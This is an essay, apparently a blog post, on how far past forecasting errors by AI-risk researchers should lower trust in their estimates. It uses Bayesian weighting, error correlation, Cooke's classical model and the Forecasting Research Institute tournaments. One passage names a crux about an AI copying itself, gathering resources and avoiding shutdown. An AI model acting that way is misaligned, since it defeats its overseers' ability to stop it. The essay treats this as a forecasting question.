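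Omnizoid's strongest evidence about how Yudkowsky reasons comes from a Facebook debate about animals. Yudkowsky held that pigs are almost certainly not conscious because they lack a certain kind of self-awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which omnizoid cites, reports wide agreement among scientists who discuss the question that all mammals are conscious. When told that most experts disagreed with him, Yudkowsky described what he *expected* their evidence to look like. Omnizoid inferred that he hadn't read it, which seems fair.

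Several commenters who defended Yudkowsky on the other two subjects thought he was wrong about pigs. One said he had only mentioned the view on social media and never asked anyone to accept it. That means he didn't have to convince others, but he still shouldn't have been so sure without looking at the evidence.

### Errors outside AI

Omnizoid also mentions the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky wrote that it "wins outright given the current state of evidence", and omnizoid relied on it in a school debate after reading him. Omnizoid says he knows nothing about quantum physics, so he doesn't list many-worlds as one of Yudkowsky's errors, but he finds Yudkowsky's confidence suspicious.

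Nobody has shown that many-worlds is false, so if Yudkowsky made an error, it was being too certain. One commenter compared him with the physicist Sean Carroll, who also favours many-worlds but says which experiments would change his mind. Someone who has read both men can see this difference even if they can't judge the physics.

Another commenter asked readers to imagine a stranger who claims to know better than the experts in more than a dozen fields, from nutrition to virology, and to estimate how likely the stranger is to be overconfident. Most of us would say very likely. This argument depends on how many groups of experts Yudkowsky has contradicted, so it would work even if he is right in a few of those disputes. It is weaker if he mostly disagrees with experts who are divided, as they are about decision theory.

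Others thought philosophy was the wrong place to look for errors. One had hoped for a mistake in something like carpentry, where a disagreement would be obvious and concrete. Another wanted somebody to compile Yudkowsky's predictions in good faith and sort them by subject. Without such a list, a reader who can't judge the zombie argument has to rely on omnizoid's judgment of who was wrong.

On AI, omnizoid quotes Jacob Cannell and takes his word that Yudkowsky is out of his depth on how close the brain comes to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Omnizoid admits that he doesn't know what the limit is, but says Cannell seems to know what he is talking about. Omnizoid had earlier found Yudkowsky just as convincing on quantum physics.

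### Questions to ask before discounting someone

These cases suggest four things to ask before giving less weight to someone's present view of AI risk because of an old mistake:

1. Is the mistake about the same subject as the present view?
2. Was it unreasonable when the person made it?
3. Has the person corrected whatever caused it?
4. Would the critic apply the same rule to somebody they agree with?

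A researcher's error about AI can be less relevant to their views on AI risk than it seems. Hinton's mistake concerned the speed of AI progress and what a particular job involves. It is a good reason to suspect that he expects new abilities too early, but a poor reason to dismiss his argument that people may lose control of a machine smarter than they are. LeCun's doubts about language models are more relevant to his reassurances, to the extent that he is calm because he thinks today's methods won't get very far. Yudkowsky's view of pigs has nothing to do with AI, but a person who is nearly certain about one subject without reading the evidence may do the same with other subjects, and he is nearly certain about AI too.

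Whether a mistake was unreasonable depends on what the person could have found out at the time. Hinton could have asked a few radiologists how they spend their days. Yudkowsky could have read the research on animals. LeCun is harder to blame for not foreseeing how well predicting text would work, since that surprised many people who had studied AI for decades.

A researcher can apologize for an error without correcting the thinking behind it. Hinton traced his mistake to a narrow focus on image analysis, and his new forecast accounts for it by giving radiologists a continuing role. LeCun has said what surprised him but still thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He may be right, and changing his mind about one thing doesn't commit him to changing it about the other. Garfinkel criticizes Yudkowsky for a lack of correction, saying that he never seemed to learn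 from his failed forecasts, including the one about nanotechnology.

Critics often fail the last test. Marcus used Hinton's radiology remark to introduce an attack on deep learning, then objected when people dismissed him by citing a famous article title. Yudkowsky answered only omnizoid's first points, said he had shown they were wrong, and called this "obvious evidence" that the rest would be no better. Omnizoid had likewise inferred from a few errors that Yudkowsky was generally unreliable.

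Discounting one researcher for an error but not another for a similar error can decide a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose she averages a worried expert's 50% chance of catastrophe with a calm expert's 2% and gets 26%. Dropping the worried expert over an old mistake would leave her with 2%, while dropping the calm one would leave her with 50%. If their mistakes were about equally serious, she has no reason to drop only one of them, and halving the weight she gives both would leave the average at 26%.

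## Calculating how far a record should change someone's weight

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in light of evidence, lets a reader calculate how much an old mistake should lower a researcher's weight. Halving the weight without that calculation is only a guess. The rule needs two numbers: the weight the researcher deserved before anyone looked at the record, and the likelihood ratio of the record. Few people in the dispute about Yudkowsky stated either number.

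### From a record to a weight

Suppose Ruth has worked on AI risk for twenty years and Tom for five. A reader first decides how much Ruth's extra experience should count. It should count for something. Garfinkel commented under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that if he had ten hours to form a view about some use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't want to ignore people who had already thought about it. But expertise doesn't guarantee good probabilities. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies judged their own uncertainty accurately. A modest advantage seems right, so this reader gives Ruth three times Tom's weight, or 75% to his 25%.

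Ruth and Tom have also forecast the same six events, and each time Ruth gave 30% to what happened and Tom gave 50%. The outcomes were therefore (0.5 / 0.3)⁶, or about 21 times, as probable on Tom's forecasts as on Ruth's. Odds of 3 to 1 in Ruth's favour become 3 to 21, and her weight falls from 75% to 12%.

This calculation treats a weight as the probability that one person's general view of AI is right and the other's is wrong. Christiano did the same when he first proposed doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own if an AI won Olympiad gold. The method can go badly wrong when neither view is right. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of two experts on a coin, where one puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. If heads and tails come up equally often, the experts keep equal weights and their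 average is a sensible 50%. But a fair coin can easily give 55 heads in 100 tosses. Each extra head multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so ten more heads than tails favour the first expert by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The reader then puts the chance of heads at about 80%, although both experts were equally wrong.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record at least cancelled the advantage of his long experience. If that advantage is 3 to 1, the record has to count against Yudkowsky by at least 3 to 1 for Garfinkel to be right. Two failures that a critic has picked from twenty claims count as evidence of overconfidence by only about 1.6 to 1, which would probably not be enough. But a failure as extreme as the nanotechnology forecast may count for more than an ordinary one.

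Ngo thought the record should count for less than that. He replied to Garfinkel that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that others have cleaner records mainly because they made no big claims. If even an excellent pioneer would probably have a few bad misses, finding some has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is a good objection to counting misses, but it doesn't justify the confidence behind them, because a pioneer can propose a bold idea and give it a 30% chance of being right.

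### Why related claims count for less

The calculation for Ruth and Tom assumed that the six forecasts were independent. But all of Ruth's might follow from one belief, such as the belief that AI will improve slowly, and then they would mostly be right or wrong together. Statisticians deal with this by working out how many independent observations would carry the same information.

An average of n independent measurements, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the variance of the average is instead v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective number of independent measurements:

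m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Six claims with a correlation of 0.5 count as 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7, independent claims. Adding more claims with the same correlation adds little, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

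If we use 1.7 instead of 6 as the exponent in Ruth's case, the likelihood ratio against her drops from 21 to 2.4, and her weight is 56% instead of 12%. This is a rough shortcut, since the formula is for averages, not likelihood ratios. Still, the same six results could leave Ruth with slightly more weight than Tom or far less, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured for AI risk researchers' claims.

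Researchers have measured the correlation between the errors of language models that grade other systems' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine such graders, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. If the errors of ChatGPT and Claude also had a correlation of 0.34 when they graded Marcus's claims, they counted as about 1.5 independent graders.

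The formula also applies to people in a pool. When Garfinkel's dozen alternatives to Yudkowsky all say 10% and he says 99%, equal weights give an average of 17%. But the twelve may have read the same papers and talked to one another. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8 independent people. If Yudkowsky is as reliable as each of them and his errors are independent of theirs, he should get about 1 / 2.8 of the weight, which raises the average to 41%. If his errors are as correlated with theirs as theirs are with each other's, equal weights are correct and the average stays at 17%. Many researchers learned the subject partly from Yudkowsky, so his errors are unlikely to be completely independent of theirs.

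A very cautious reader who can't tell how the experts' errors are related might follow just one expert. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) models a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best result that can be guaranteed in the worst case. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best policy is to follow a single source and ignore the rest. This lends some support to adopting one expert's view whole. But someone reading about AI risk doesn't know how good each source is, so they could easily pick the wrong one.

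### Correcting the probabilities or the weight

A reader who finds that someone is overconfident can recalibrate that person's stated probabilities, which means translating them into more accurate ones. The reader can instead leave the probabilities alone and give the person less weight in the pool.

Weather forecasts show when to recalibrate someone's claims and when to give them less weight. When one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains 75% of the time, and when she gives a 10% chance, it rains 25% of the time. Anyone who knows this can read her 90% as 75% and her 10% as 25%, and then rely on her fully. Another forecaster says 90% or 10% at random, and it rains half the time after either forecast. Recalibrating him turns every forecast into 50%, so his forecasts deserve no weight. A list of failed confident predictions can't distinguish the two forecasters. We need to know how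 often it rained after their 10% forecasts as well as after their 90% forecasts.

The first forecaster's translation halves her log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of her odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, or 75%. A 99% credence in catastrophe means odds of 99 to 1, which become 9.9 to 1, or about 91%. The same correction raises a 5% credence to about 19%, because someone who says 5% is also far from 50% and may also be overconfident. A reader who corrects only the worried expert is assuming that the calm one isn't overconfident, which she ought to check.

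Garfinkel suspected Yudkowsky of both overconfidence and a bias towards catastrophe, which call for different corrections. Halving the log-odds corrects for overconfidence, and dividing the odds by ten corrects for a bias towards catastrophe. Both turn 99% into 91%, but halving the log-odds leaves 50% unchanged, while dividing the odds by ten lowers it to 9%. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at about 50% in the early 2010s. Someone who thinks he is overconfident has no reason to change that figure unless they also think he exaggerates dangers, in which case they should lower it a lot.

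Ngo preferred recalibration. He and Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but Ngo thought readers should correct for this and then still give the corrected view a lot of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo halved the 90% to 45% and gave it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is only about twice the 10% that Yudkowsky's critics would give, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely matters in deciding whether to fund research. He warned against converting measures of calibration directly into weights. But his own correction is cruder than halving the log-odds, because it would also make a calm expert's estimate more extreme, turning 5% into 2.5%.

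Another commenter had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%, and thought this was too high by much more than a factor of two. Halving the log-odds of that estimate gives 99%. The chance of doom falls by only about one percentage point, but the chance of survival rises from one in ten thousand to about one in a hundred. The correction therefore looks small or large depending on which of these the reader needs to know.

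Even a good record leaves the size of the correction uncertain. If fifteen of a person's twenty 90% claims came true, the best guess is that their 90% claims come true 75% of the time. But the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and extending the same scaling to a 99% claim gives a corrected figure anywhere from about 52% to 99%. A reader who has already lowered someone's 99% to 91% because of the record would count the same failures twice if she also lowered the person's weight because of them. To lower the weight too, she needs further evidence, such as signs that the person's confident claims come true no more often than the tentative ones.

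### Averaging 99% with 5%

Garfinkel told Ngo that it matters whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%, and that knowing we should take it seriously isn't enough. A reader who trusts both someone who says 5% and someone who says 99% has to choose how much weight to give each person and which rule to use to pool their estimates. The simplest rule is a linear average of the probabilities, which gives 52% with equal weights. Another is to average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. With equal weights, this is the same as multiplying the odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 19 and taking the square root, which gives about 2.3 to 1, or 70%.

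| Estimates | Weight of the worried expert | Linear average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 5% | 0.5 | 52% | 70% |
| 99% and 5% | 0.1 | 14% | 10% |
| 91% and 5% (worried expert recalibrated) | 0.5 | 48% | 42% |
| 91% and 5% (worried expert recalibrated) | 0.1 | 14% | 8% |
| 91% and 19% (both recalibrated) | 0.5 | 55% | 60% |
| 91% and 19% (both recalibrated) | 0.1 | 26% | 25% |

The choice of weight affects the answer most. Cutting the worried expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the linear answer by 38 points and the log-odds answer by 60. Switching between the linear and log-odds rules changes the answer by 18 points at equal weights and by 4 at the lower weight. At that lower weight, recalibrating the worried expert has little effect, but recalibrating the calm expert nearly doubles the linear answer.

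Cutting the worried expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 requires evidence of 9 to 1 against her, though people change their trust in a researcher by this much after reading a single blog post. Under the assumptions that made the Olympiad bet worth a factor of about 1.07, the cut would take 33 independent results of the same strength, all going against her.

The two rules also treat near-certainty differently. If the worried expert says 99.99% instead of 99%, the equal-weight linear average rises by half a point, while the log-odds average rises from 70% to 96%. An expert who said 100% would force the log-odds answer to 100%, which seems dangerous when the complaint is that people are overconfident. But the linear average handles very low probabilities badly. An expert with a weight of 0.1 who says 99% keeps the answer above 9.9%, even if everyone else has excellent reasons for saying one in a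 million.

Statisticians have another reason to like averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking geometric means of the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. Colson and Cooke note that some have recommended geometric averaging because it is "externally Bayesian", meaning that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are pooled. The linear average can fail this test. Suppose new evidence has an 80% probability if catastrophe is coming and a 20% probability if it is not. Updating the pooled 52% gives 81%, but if the experts update first, they reach 99.7% and 17%, which average 59%.

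The reader can fix this by updating the weights as well. The worried expert gave the evidence a 79% chance of appearing, and the calm one gave it a 23% chance. Multiplying their equal weights by these figures gives the worried expert 78% of the total, and the linear average is then 81% with either method. So a reader who uses linear averages should keep adjusting people's weights as results come in, using the same rule that moved weight from Ruth to Tom.

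### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have weighted experts by their track records for decades. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency have paid for when they needed estimates they couldn't get from data. The analyst asks a panel of experts the client's questions and some test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.

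For each question, an expert typically gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains that the calibration score is a p-value. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

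With ten test questions, an expert whose true answers fall into the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times scores about 0.83. One whose true answers fall into them 3, 2, 2 and 3 times scores about 0.002, because six of the ten fell outside a span that should have held nine. The information score then rewards experts for giving narrow ranges, by measuring how far their answers are from a broad default spread. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe how the two scores combine to produce the weights. An expert's weight is proportional to:

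calibration × information, if calibration is at or above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Calibration affects the product far more than information does. Even if the second expert in the example had twice the information score of the first, her weight would be less than half a per cent of the first expert's, if she passed the cut-off at all. Differences this large are normal. In the 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015 that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions.

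Cooke doesn't simply add up Brier scores because well-calibrated and poorly calibrated forecasts can have the same total. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss scores 0.25 each time, whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times. The total is less misleading when compared with another forecaster's. If all 100 tosses landed heads, someone who had said 90% each time would score 0.01 per toss instead of 0.25.

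### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions used to set the weights. That test favors performance weights, because they were fitted to those answers. The correct answers to the real questions rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage in combined score shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

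Earlier tests gave less clear results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against his method, and the coin example shows why. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights. If one tail is left out, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the pool always does badly on the toss it has to predict. The example shows that the bias is real, but not how much of Clemen's or Lin and Cheng's results it explains.

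The new evidence has limits too. Cooke judged his own method with his own scores. A separate team led by Justin Eggstaff used a simpler measure and found the performance-weighted median closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from splitting the questions of about 60 studies in every possible way, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests. In four of the 33 newer studies, equal weights did better no matter how many questions the analyst used to set the performance weights.

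Performance weights did better overall because their answers were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. But their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. People usually look up AI researchers' records to guard against overconfidence, and equal weights did that slightly better in these studies. Performance weighting also helped more when the panel had at least one well-calibrated expert, which a reader can't assume on a new subject.

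### Why informal records don't meet the model's conditions

Public arguments about AI researchers' track records lack nearly everything the classical model uses. In that model, all the experts answer the same questions, but Hinton made predictions about radiology, Yudkowsky about nanotechnology and Marcus about deep learning. The model also requires stated probabilities for every answer, and most old claims about AI have none. Finally, the analyst chooses the test questions before seeing how anyone does on them, while critics usually look for predictions that failed.

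The model's p-value also treats the test questions as independent. If six of ten AI forecasts fail because the forecaster was wrong about computing power, the score counts that one mistake six times. The weights are unstable even in well-run studies, where removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Weights based on a list of two or three famous misses would be even less stable.

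An organiser could test AI researchers properly by asking a dozen of them for 5%, 50% and 95% values on ten or fifteen quantities, such as OpenAI's revenue next year, the computing power behind the largest new model and the scores on several benchmarks. The questions would need to cover more than how fast AI improves, so that they don't all test the same judgement. AI Digest's survey already asks everyone the same questions. It would be harder to recruit the researchers whom newcomers most often defer to.

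## Whether near-term accuracy carries over to estimates of catastrophe

Even a well-run test of this kind would only measure how well researchers predict things like revenue and benchmark scores. Using the results to decide whose probability of extinction to believe assumes that people who predict these things well also estimate extinction risk well. That is plausible up to a point, since careful reasoning and honesty about what one doesn't know help with both. But forecasters can often predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, which they can't do for human extinction.

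The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for direct evidence on whether near-term accuracy carries over to estimates of catastrophe. One of its researchers, Philip Tetlock, pioneered the study of superforecasters, people selected for their unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters mostly earned that name on questions about politics and economics that resolved within about two years, so nobody knew how accurate they would be about AI or the distant future.

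### The persuasion tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and asked them about AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. Some questions would resolve within two or three years, and others in 2030, 2050 or 2100. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers.

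Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers couldn't reward people for correctly predicting extinction, so they mostly paid participants for persuading others, predicting smaller events on the way to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would say. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

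The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. All the figures are median probabilities for the period up to 2100:

| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. The researchers point out that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Another possible explanation is that these participants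 expected business as usual until a sudden end, as Yudkowsky thought he did. Someone who believes that ought to make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Neither group was a representative sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may therefore have entered the subject because they were already worried. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

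### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. The table shows how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, and the last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters':

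| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts gave a gold medal about the same chance as Christiano did, 8%, and the superforecasters were much further off. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But a single belief about how fast AI would improve probably influenced all four forecasts. If the four results amount to little more than one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

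Even a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favor could not move a reader's estimate of extinction very far. Someone who gave the two groups' medians equal weight would start with a 1.7% chance of extinction from AI. Shifting nearly all the weight to the experts would raise this only to 3%, the experts' own median. The result also provides no evidence about people like Yudkowsky, whose estimates are many times higher than either group's.

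The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The group that expected faster change was therefore more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

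Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would put it ahead of roughly five in six individuals. Someone who knew nothing about the participants would therefore have done better to follow the median than to pick one of them.

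### No link between accuracy and risk estimates

The institute then divided participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. It found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This test could have missed a weak relation. If the institute scored all 169 people and there was no relation, chance would produce a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15 about 95% of the time. The test would therefore miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time, but would almost always detect one of 0.3. If the institute scored fewer people, the test would miss correlations of these sizes more often.

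That calculation treats a person's score as an exact measure of skill, but a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Suppose 40% of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. The observed correlation would then be the true one multiplied by √0.4, or about 0.63, so a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.19. The test would fail to detect this correlation about three times in ten. Adding participants would help only partly, because they would all be forecasting the same 38 events. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, everyone who had predicted rapid progress would have scored worse.

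The risk estimates are probably noisy too. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already formed opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a lot. Such noise would also push the correlation towards zero.

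Another reason for the null result is that the participants most and least concerned about AI mostly agreed about the near future. The tournament's report compared the two groups' forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement. If two people give almost the same forecasts for 2024, they will get almost the same score, even if their forecasts for 2100 differ widely.

The institute tested whether accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates than inaccurate ones, not whether their accuracy carries over. Suppose the best estimate of extinction risk is 3% and all the accurate forecasters give that figure, while the inaccurate forecasters split evenly among 0.3%, 3% and 30%. Accuracy on near-term questions would then be an excellent guide to accuracy on extinction risk, yet both groups would have a median of 3%. Detecting this pattern would require comparing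 how widely the estimates vary within each group.

Within the tournament, the participants who forecast best were neither more nor less worried than the rest, so this test does not yet give a reason to put extra trust in either the low estimates or the high ones. That undermines a common argument for thinking the danger is small, which is that superforecasters, who have proven records, put it far lower than the experts do.

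A reader of the tournament's announcement noticed that two other forecasting sources with excellent records, the group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may give higher estimates because it is popular with people who already worry about such risks.

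### What events before 2030 could settle

If near-term forecasts don't separate worried people from calm ones, the organisers may have asked about the wrong events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts in April and May 2023 to look for better questions. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030.

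They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The two groups stayed far apart even though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

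One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. Knowing the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

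A crux that looks weak on average can still matter a lot to one person. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% after a yes and lower it to 0.41% after a no. A yes would more than triple her estimate but leave it far below the concerned group's.

Commonly discussed topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, did not seem to be strong cruxes in the disagreement about catastrophe. Most published scorecards measure these topics because they are easy to check. So when *AI 2027* is nearly right about OpenAI's revenue or wrong about a programming benchmark, neither side should change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much.

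The two groups made similar forecasts on some major questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the sceptics giving a median date of 2450 and the concerned group 2045. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

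Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning you trust suggests that important new evidence has appeared. If so, the participants were planning to defer to their peers, and a newcomer who counts each participant's view separately in 2030 will count some of the same evidence more than once.

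The study was small, and the institute recruited people who already disagreed strongly. The participants also had to predict how they would react to events years away, and people don't always change their minds when they expect to. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) continued the search in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions meant to be informative about AI risk.

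### What underestimating progress says about risk

The institute has also begun a project called LEAP, which repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This differs somewhat from the tournament, where it was mainly the superforecasters who had been too cautious.

Some of the panel's answers are hard to score. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, objected that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in December 2030. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 30% of the panel to call it slow. She would answer 30% for the slow scenario, even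 though she gives it no chance of being the best description. The commenter was not certain that the institute had misreported the answers, but anyone scoring them would first need to settle what they measure.

If people who say catastrophe is unlikely keep being surprised by how capable AI is, their low estimates may depend on the assumption that AI will improve more slowly than it does. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. If the sceptics' assumption produced both their low benchmark forecasts and their low extinction estimates, the failure of those forecasts should reduce our trust in the estimates. But the same assumption helped forecasters on most of the tournament's resolved questions, and they would have done better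 on climate technology by relying on it more.

The opposing view is that progress and catastrophe are separate questions. A very capable AI might be easy to control, and the experts' error is about capability only. The tournament's organisers collected some evidence on this in a survey after it ended. They asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070:

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
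|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The figures in the first row differ from the tournament's medians because only some participants answered the survey, including fewer than 25 of the domain experts. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed an early date for AGI, so they clearly thought timing mattered. But the experts' estimate rose too. It was about nine times the superforecasters' estimate without the assumption and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once AGI exists.

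I'd be wrong to treat every low estimate the same way, so it helps to ask why a particular person's is low.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4%. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of very powerful AI this century and a 2% chance that it would kill everyone if it is built. Ben thinks powerful AI is 80% likely but has only a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. If recent progress persuades both that powerful AI is 95% likely, Anna's estimate rises to 1.9% and Ben's to just under 0.5%. A reader deferring to Anna should therefore revise her estimate much more than a reader deferring to Ben.

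The same reasoning limits how much credit people worried about AI should get for predicting rapid progress. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to listen to him about when AI will automate programming, but it is weaker support for his view that people could lose control of AI. A forecaster can be right about the speed of AI progress without special knowledge of AI's goals.

### Why extinction forecasts never build a record

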